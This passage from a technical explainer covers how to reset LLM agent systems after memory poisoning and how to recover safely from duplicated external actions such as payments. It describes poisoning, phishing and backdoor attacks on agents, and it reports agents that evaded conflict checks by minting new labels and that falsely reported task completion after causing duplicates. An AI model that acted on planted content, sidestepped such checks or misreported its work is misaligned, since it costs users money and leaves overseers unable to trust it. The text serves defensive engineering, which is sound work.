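| Rewind to after first contact | Returns if the saved context contained it | Stays, or returns with the checkpoint |
| Rewind to before first contact | Goes, until an agent retrieves the record or rereads the page | Goes only if the checkpoint includes memory |

None of these changes the seller's page. Failover doesn't help either, since the second model receives the same context.

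Clearing both memory and context therefore helps only temporarily while the page is still there. Suppose the purchasing system opens the page in one task out of ten and stores the claim on 98% of those visits, as the unprotected agents did. The chance that the claim is back in memory after 20 tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.098)^20, or 87%. An operator has to block the page, or stop agents from storing what they read there, before clearing anything.

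Restoring a checkpoint can undo a successful clean-up. If the operator removes the claim on Wednesday and a crash on Thursday makes the harness load Tuesday's checkpoint, the claim returns with no new attack. (Someone who can provoke a restore might do this deliberately.)

The operator also has to know where agents store their memories. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks through the files that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep between sessions, including memory files, behavioural preferences and knowledge bases. A restart that clears the context and the current project could easily leave all three in place.

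### The simulated towns

The best-known example of planted content resurfacing comes from Emergence World 2, an experiment by the New York start-up Emergence AI. The fullest account is *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), from the Hungarian science news site Qubit. The company built eight identical simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on one model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth mixed models. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia, and together they made more than 850,000 model calls.

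On day four, the researchers began a phishing campaign in three waves. The first two messages linked to a page that promised free money and supplied code to run, and the third put the code in the message itself. Grok's town had already collapsed that day, when all its agents ran out of energy. In each of the seven other towns, agents recognised the threat and warned their neighbours.

None of the towns removed what the attack had left behind. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the Gemini town, about 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent found the malicious link in an old message and tried to open it. The researchers had already taken the page down, so the attempt did no harm. Techno-Science describes the link as one the agents had remembered, but Qubit's more detailed account places it in the message,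 so clearing the agents' long-term notes would not have removed it.

On day ten, a false memo claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including the town. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a refutation after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false memo stayed in the shared record. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the refutation.

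The setting was highly artificial. The agents had tools for theft and arson. They had to spend money to refill their energy, and any agent whose energy stayed at zero for 24 hours faced permanent deletion, so they had an unusually strong reason to try code that promised free money. Techno-Science notes that the researchers built the environment to expose weaknesses. Each model had only one town to itself, so differences between those towns could be due to chance as well as to the model. Emergence sells services based on the kind of protection it recommends, although Qubit reports that Emergence's data are public.

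The 46-hour episode shows that planted content can resurface after a long delay. The accounts describe no reset of the agents' memories after the attack, so the episode doesn't show how often such content survives an attempt to clear it.

### Attacks that start quietly

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied the delay. They examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a multi-step record of an agent with memory under attack, according to the colleague's article, republished by Stuff. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers followed the agent's behaviour over time rather than recording only whether an attack succeeded.

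Backdoor attacks, which wait for a particular cue, and slow drift, which changes behaviour gradually, could pass evaluations of individual steps. Their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also looked worse at one stage and milder at the next before they fully developed. An operator who saw the behaviour improve after a reset might therefore credit the reset when the attack had only entered a milder stage.

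The attacks were simulated, so the figure of 2,614 doesn't measure how often real agents are compromised. The article doesn't name the models or give success rates. It shows that delayed effects occur, but not how common or how long the delays are.

Published success rates for memory attacks need similar care. Dong and colleagues' method got its content stored more than 95% of the time and succeeded more than 70% of the time on models such as GPT-4o-mini. But those figures came from idealised conditions, according to later work on health-record agents cited in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

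### Defences and what they cost

One approach is to stop outside material from acting as instructions. Models don't do this reliably, so Emergence concludes that the surrounding system should enforce it. Emergence argues that an agent shouldn't be able to run outside code, pay an unknown address or save a stranger's message in its notes, whether or not it recognises the danger. Among the 95 failed runs discussed earlier, separating untrusted data from the agents' actions would have addressed only four errors, presumably because the rest were accidents. This separation matters much more when someone has planted the text. It doesn't stop a false fact, such as a wrong price on the seller's page, because there is no instruction to block.

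Restricting who can write to memory also seems an obvious safeguard. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which content enters an agent's memory. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* lists parties who might misuse write access, including a compromised plugin, an insider and anyone who shares the store. But the seller doesn't need write access, because the research agent writes the seller's claim to memory. Permission therefore has to depend on where the content came from as well as which program is writing it. A harness could let the research agent save web content to its own notes but require approval before any of it enters shared memory, although this would delay useful facts too.

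Quarantine applies the same idea to records already stored. In the *memorywire* test described earlier, removing records by source worked far better than looking for suspicious wording. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, however, a generic classifier perfectly separated infected memories from clean ones by their wording. The results probably differ because an instruction to copy itself into other files looks odd in an agent's notes, while "approved seller" looks normal.

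TechRadar describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint that combines these methods. The harness would store each memory with its source and a risk score, and hold any memory that contradicts an existing entry until the user confirms it. The confirmation step would catch a planted claim about a new supplier only if memory already named a different one. TechRadar points out that scoring doesn't change how an agent treats a false memory that gets through.

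Expiry limits how long a planted record can last. Promptfoo's *Agent Persistent Memory Poisoning* lists a version in which older entries gradually lose weight and the harness ignores any that fall below a trust threshold, though it documents no independent reproduction of the results. If an agent rereads the source page every fortnight and saves the claim again, a record that expires after 30 days will never disappear. Expiry also removes true records, and the office's $300 limit may well be older than the seller's claim and so expire first.

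The most dependable remedy, when the operator knows when the false claim or planted instruction first arrived, is to restore a clean copy of memory stored where the agents can't write. *When Agents Remember Too Much* did this between tests, using a snapshot of five ordinary working days that contained nothing malicious. The researchers knew exactly when each attack began, but an operator usually doesn't. If the harness keeps daily copies for two weeks and a false claim arrived a month ago, every copy contains it. Restoring an older copy also discards everything the agents have correctly learned since.

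Few studies report how much a defence impairs ordinary work. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 16.7% and a score of 77.8% on harmless tasks for one version of its defence, a trained model that judges the agent's record of actions. Only 18 harmless tasks remained for testing after training, so that score probably means 14 of 18, and some of the other four might have failed even without the defence. The attacks in this test came from the user rather than a web page. For groups of agents, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that defences which slow the spread of malicious instructions can also impair collaboration.

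Rechecking every memory before use would avoid many of these problems, but *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* argues that this would defeat the purpose of having a memory. A reasonable compromise is to recheck only before important actions, such as a payment. The planner would then check the price on the seller's page and the approval in the office's own records, since the seller's page can't confirm the office's decision.

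A defence that learns can also need a reset. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a system that writes its own security rules after seeing a harmful run. An attacker can provoke such a run and lead the system to write an overly broad rule, which blocks the original attack but also keeps blocking legitimate work. Clearing the agents' memories would leave that rule in place.

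### Telling when a reset is complete

A reset is complete when no agent can reach the planted content, either in a store or at its source. The order of the work matters, because agents that are still running can put back what the operator has just removed:

1. Pause all the agents, including any that seem unaffected, and stop writes to memory.
2. Block the source, or remove the planted text if the operator controls it.
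3. Find the first contact, using whatever provenance the harness has recorded.
4. Clean every store written to since then: contexts, summaries, notes, shared files, old messages, caches and learned security rules.
5. Mark later checkpoints as unsafe, so that an automatic resume can't load them.
6. Restart the agents together.

Afterwards, an operator learns more from searching the stores than from watching how the agents behave. Suppose the seller's claim is still in memory, one task in 50 retrieves it, and an agent that retrieves it acts on it 60% of the time. Each ordinary task then has a 1.2% chance of revealing the problem. The problem would not appear in 79% of 20-task tests, and the operator would need to run about 250 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

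Targeted tests are much more efficient. If the operator knows what was planted and asks for a purchase from this seller, three independent attempts that retrieve the record would miss it only about 6% of the time. If the operator doesn't know the cue, they have to run varied tasks over a longer period. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) suggests watching meanwhile for a memory read followed by an outgoing email, because attacks that sent data out by email in the systems studied had to read from memory first. A harness can detect that sequence only if the agent reads memory through visible tool calls, and many harnesses insert memories into the context automatically instead.

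Even if the stores are clean after a reset and the agents pass the test, an agent can pick up the planted instruction again if the page containing it is still accessible. The operator should therefore repeat the search after the agents have gone back to their usual sources. The operator can also rehearse the reset to find gaps in advance, by putting a harmless, easily recognised sentence on a test page, letting the agents read it, carrying out the reset and then searching every store for the sentence.

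## Actions outside the system that a reset cannot undo

Suppose the payment service had not enforced the office's $300 budget. The buyer orders 20 boxes, the payment service charges $1,000, and the harness crashes before saving another checkpoint. The latest checkpoint is still C, saved just after the planner approved the order.

If the harness resumes from C, the buyer finds an approved order but no record of having placed it, so it orders another 20 boxes, and the office has now paid $2,000. If an operator instead notices the first charge and rewinds to A, the research agent may read the price correctly, in which case the planner rejects the purchase as over budget. The agents' records then contain the right price and no order, but the office has still paid $1,000 and 200 items are on their way.

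The order and the payment are external effects, meaning changes in systems the agents do not control. Restoring context and workspace files, as AgentRewind does, leaves these effects in place and deletes the agents' record of causing them.

Designers of distributed systems call this the output commit problem. Before sending an output, their programs usually save enough state to return to the same point after a crash. The recipient can recognise a repeat only if the program then sends the same output again, and a language model might send a different one.

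### Saving before or after the order

A harness cannot make recovery safe just by choosing whether to save a checkpoint before or after an action. *Safe to Resume?* tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and deliberately interrupted every run between the action and the save. When the harness acted first, 90 of the 96 recoveries failed, typically because the agent repeated something it had already done. When it saved first, 93 failed, because the checkpoint could record an action that had never happened. Since every run was interrupted at this point, the figures don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

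Developers can still reduce the risk of repeating an external action by saving progress soon after it. In one LangGraph workflow from the same study, a single node submitted a payment and then fetched the receipt. When the fetch failed, LangGraph reran the whole node, including the payment. If the two steps had been separate nodes, LangGraph could have saved its progress after the payment.

The study also looked for wider problems in 1,735 runs (347 tasks on each of five systems). It restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and checked for five kinds of mismatch. One run could have several of these problems. The purchasing examples in the table are illustrations.

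| Problem after a restore | Example in the purchasing system | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits some internal state | The approval returns without the price record | 67.2% |
| Restored parts come from different moments | The approval is newer than the price record | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The seller has raised its price since the approval | 11.4% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | The planner approves an order it had rejected | 67.7% |
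| An external effect remains but its record is gone | The buyer orders again | 2.3% |

Lost records of external effects were rare mainly because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated households. The rate is likely to be higher in an office that lets agents buy things.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines only cases where an agent had already changed something before it failed. The cases come from recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Agents there write blocks of code that call several services, so a block can fail on its third call after the first two have taken effect. The agent's next steps did harm in 30 of 143 such cases. The estimated rate is 24.6% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. Of the 30 agents, 20 repeated an effect, four deleted something the user already had, and six made a new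 mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None had repaired the harm by the end of the run.

The agents in these runs repeated completed work even though they had not been reset and still had the error in their context. However, most of the models were small or old, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app.

### Why idempotency keys fail after a restore

The usual protection against doing something twice is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with a request. The service stores the key with its response. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored response without repeating the action. The buyer could then submit the same order five times with the same key, and the seller would ship the 20 boxes only once.

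This works only if the buyer sends the same key each time. If it created the key after checkpoint C, restoring C deletes the key, and the buyer creates another. The seller then can't tell a repeated order from a genuine second one. The buyer may also reword the order, from "20 boxes of ten" to "200 items", so a service that looks for identical requests won't detect the duplicate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text even when the model always picks its most likely output.

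Any program that generates a random key after a checkpoint has this problem. Conventional workflow engines can avoid it by recording the key the first time and reusing it when they replay the step. An agent framework can do the same unless it relies on the model to generate the key.

Models reuse keys reliably in some conditions. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated services that timed out or failed in other ways. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In tests where a timed-out request went through later, agents retried with the original key in 432 cases, and none caused a duplicate. Agents changed the key in only two cases, and both led to duplicates. Most of the other duplicates came from first attempts without a key.

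Agents did much worse in other studies. Trofimov and Novikov cite *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), in which agents created new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. In their own pilot, with 17 cases and GPT-OSS-20B, Trofimov and Novikov asked the model to label each action so that software could block repeats. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new labels. Three times, the software reported a conflict with completed work, and the model avoided it by creating another label.

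These studies differ in the models they used and in what the agent could see. In Li's tests, the agent still had its first request in its context and could copy the key. In the pilot, the agent was rewriting a failed block of code and had to recognise that a new call repeated an old one. After a restore to C, the buyer doesn't have the first request, so a better model would not solve the problem.

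### Duplicates and reused approvals

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks and products, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Claude Code and Google's Agent Development Kit. They found at least 45 reports of repeated or stale tool effects, with at least one report for each of the 12. They found no framework that guarantees each external action happens exactly once. Some reports describe agents sending emails twice or repeating charges. In Cursor, a programming tool, undoing one agent's work also reverted work by unrelated agents.

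These are user reports, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Some also describe failures that a restore didn't cause. For example, LiveKit, which developers use to build voice agents, could call tools twice because it began preparing a reply early.

Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B. The agent had to make a payment through a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. The checkpoint came just before the payment. After a restore, the agent paid again with a new reference number in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without a restore, it never paid twice.

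Ten trials with one model can't establish a general rate. The comparison is also weaker than it seems, because an agent that runs without interruption has little reason to pay twice. A more informative comparison would have restored the agent and given it the original reference number, to isolate the effect of the new number.

A second experiment tested single-use approvals, such as a code from a manager that authorises the buyer to place one order. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before the buyer used the code, the code looks unused again. The simulated server accepted a reused code in both trials when it checked only that the code was genuine, but rejected every reuse when it kept a record of used codes.

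Two trials are enough to show that this can happen, and the result follows from how the servers work. The record of used codes must survive the restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which a single-use code reappeared after an operator restored the database of HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and access codes. They and *Safe to Resume?* also show that people could exploit restores deliberately.

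### Let the harness create the key

The harness can create a key for each intended action before the model writes the request. It might combine the purchase number with the step, as in "purchase 418, place order", and save the key where a restore can't delete it. When the buyer submits the order, the harness attaches this key in place of any the model supplied. After a restore, it attaches the same key again.

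Li recommends this approach and tested a simpler version that added keys automatically. When all services accepted keys, agents completed every action exactly once in 99% of the runs with faults, but these tests did not include restores.

Keys work only if the service accepts them, and many services don't. In Li's simulation, which follows the conventions of real services, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one.

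The harness also has to decide which requests have the same purpose. Suppose the planner approved 20 boxes before a restore and approves 15 after it. The new request could be a correction to the first order or an additional order. If the harness attaches the old key, a service that compares the details of the two requests will probably reject the new one, and someone has to resolve the conflict.

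Calculating the key from the contents of the request avoids having to store it, but Trofimov and Novikov found that this often goes wrong. In their 30 harmful recoveries, such keys would have matched every harmful action in only 14 to 18 cases, depending on which details the key included. This total would not have included any of the six recoveries with a wrong new action, because that action had no earlier one to match. In 30 of the confirmed cases, the keys would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent that emptied its shopping cart sometimes had to add the same product again.

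Even a perfect key only prevents repeats. If the first order is already a mistake, the key ensures that the office makes it once.

### Keep a log of external effects

The harness can record external actions in a log that it never rolls back. It logs each request and its key before sending the request, then adds the result when it arrives. After every restore, it reviews all entries made since the checkpoint.

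| Log entry | What it means | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | The harness never sent the request | Send it if the agents still want it |
| Request without a result | The action may or may not have happened | Resend with the same key, or ask the service what happened |
| Request and result | The service has responded | Return the saved result instead of sending again |

In the purchasing system, the planner rejects the purchase after the rewind to A, so the buyer never submits a second order that a key could match to the first. The harness can find the $1,000 charge only by checking the log. It can then tell the planner that an order for 20 boxes has gone through, and the planner or a person can decide whether to cancel it.

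An entry without a result is the hardest to handle. If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness or agent can check the service's records for the order before retrying. The six strongest models Li tested usually did this. When the action had succeeded but the response was lost after a timeout, they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. They caused duplicates in 56% of cases when the original request was still in progress, because the records didn't show it yet.

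Waiting longer before checking helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li proves that without such a limit, no method based only on checking is completely safe. An agent cannot distinguish a lost request from a late one, so if it eventually retries lost requests, it will also retry any that are late enough. In tests with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting until an hour after the original request gave the right outcome in 84% of runs, but the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Automatic keys gave the right outcome in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes on average.

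An unreliable way to check can be worse than none. The strongest models caused duplicates in 13% of cases where they could not look up the result, and in 28% to 31% where they could. Without a lookup, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. Real operators may know less, but they can often phone the seller.

Operators also shouldn't rely on the agent's final report to find duplicates. In Li's main test, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs where they caused a duplicate. The log and the payment service's records are better evidence.

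### Return the recorded answer

If the log contains a completed order, the harness can intercept a repeated request and return the saved confirmation. The restored buyer then continues as though it had just placed the order, and the seller receives no second order.

This requires the harness to recognise a repeated request that the agent has reworded. ACRFence, a safeguard proposed by Zheng and colleagues, would use a language model to compare the new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and focusing on those that show the purpose, such as the amount and recipient. If the purpose matched, ACRFence would return the recorded answer. Otherwise, it would block the request, show the agent the earlier action, and require the agent to start a separate branch explicitly. It would also warn the agent about approvals the agent had already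 used.

Zheng and colleagues did not build ACRFence, so nobody knows how accurate its comparison would be. It could miss a reworded repeat of an order, which would waste money, or mistake a genuine second order for a repeat, which would leave the office without something it needs.

A recorded answer can also be out of date. If the seller has cancelled the order since the crash, the buyer will rely on the saved confirmation and wrongly tell the planner that the boxes are on their way. The harness should check the order's current status before using an old answer for anything important.

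### Hold actions back until checks pass

The buyer can put an order in a queue instead of placing it immediately. The harness sends it only after a reviewer has compared the price with the seller's page and confirmed that the total is within budget. Until then, the order exists only inside the system, so a rewind that includes the queue can delete it. Trofimov and Novikov suggest holding back all of a code block's changes until the block succeeds, but they did not test this.

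Queuing is the only one of these remedies that could have stopped the first wrong order, and only if the reviewer had noticed that the price was wrong.

Some steps can't wait. The planner may need the seller's confirmation before it can arrange delivery, and the last boxes may sell out while the order is queued. If the seller offers reservations, the office can make one and later confirm it or let it lapse.

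A crash after the harness sends a queued order can still leave the outcome unknown, so the order needs a key and a log entry too.

### Compensating actions

The system may be able to offset an action that has already happened, for example by refunding a payment. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise this for databases, which they called a "saga". A saga splits a long task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each one with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. If T₄ fails after the first three steps succeed, the system runs C₃, then C₂, then C₁. It compensates for the most recent step first because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

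*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to teams of language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, SagaLLM can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight. It can also use a record of the dependencies between bookings to cancel only the affected ones and replan that part of the trip.

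In the usual saga, developers write the compensating steps. SagaLLM has language models write them and checks them before the workflow begins. When the workflow books a trip, a separate validation agent checks each booking before and after another agent makes it. If a check fails after the booking, a coordinator starts the cancellations.

The coordinator saves the instructions for cancelling a booking only after the booking has succeeded and passed its check. If the system crashes after booking a flight but before saving those instructions, it may have no record that the flight needs to be cancelled. Writing a log entry before making the booking would reduce this risk.

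Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems, not with real bookings or refunds. Two problems were about a family's Thanksgiving dinner and two about travel to a wedding, and the comparison was with plans from four models in March 2025. In one wedding problem, Pat drives to the airport to collect two friends, and at 1 pm an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which Pat set out for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already been there at 12:40 and left. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a permanent log, so a new plan has to start from what has already happened.

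This resembles the restored buyer's problem, but compensation in these tests meant changing a schedule. Chang and Geng discuss the cases individually and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. The tests therefore give some support to keeping a log of completed actions, but very little evidence about compensating for real actions.

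Many effects cannot be fully remedied. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message. A hotel may charge for a cancellation, and deleted data can be recovered only if someone kept a copy.

Before the system reverses an action, it must also know what it did. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began. A compensating step should target only the order or item recorded in the log, not everything that looks similar.

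For the $1,000 purchase, the buyer could ask the seller to cancel the order or accept a return. If the harness crashes during that request, it will again have no record of whether the action happened, so the cancellation needs its own key and log entry.
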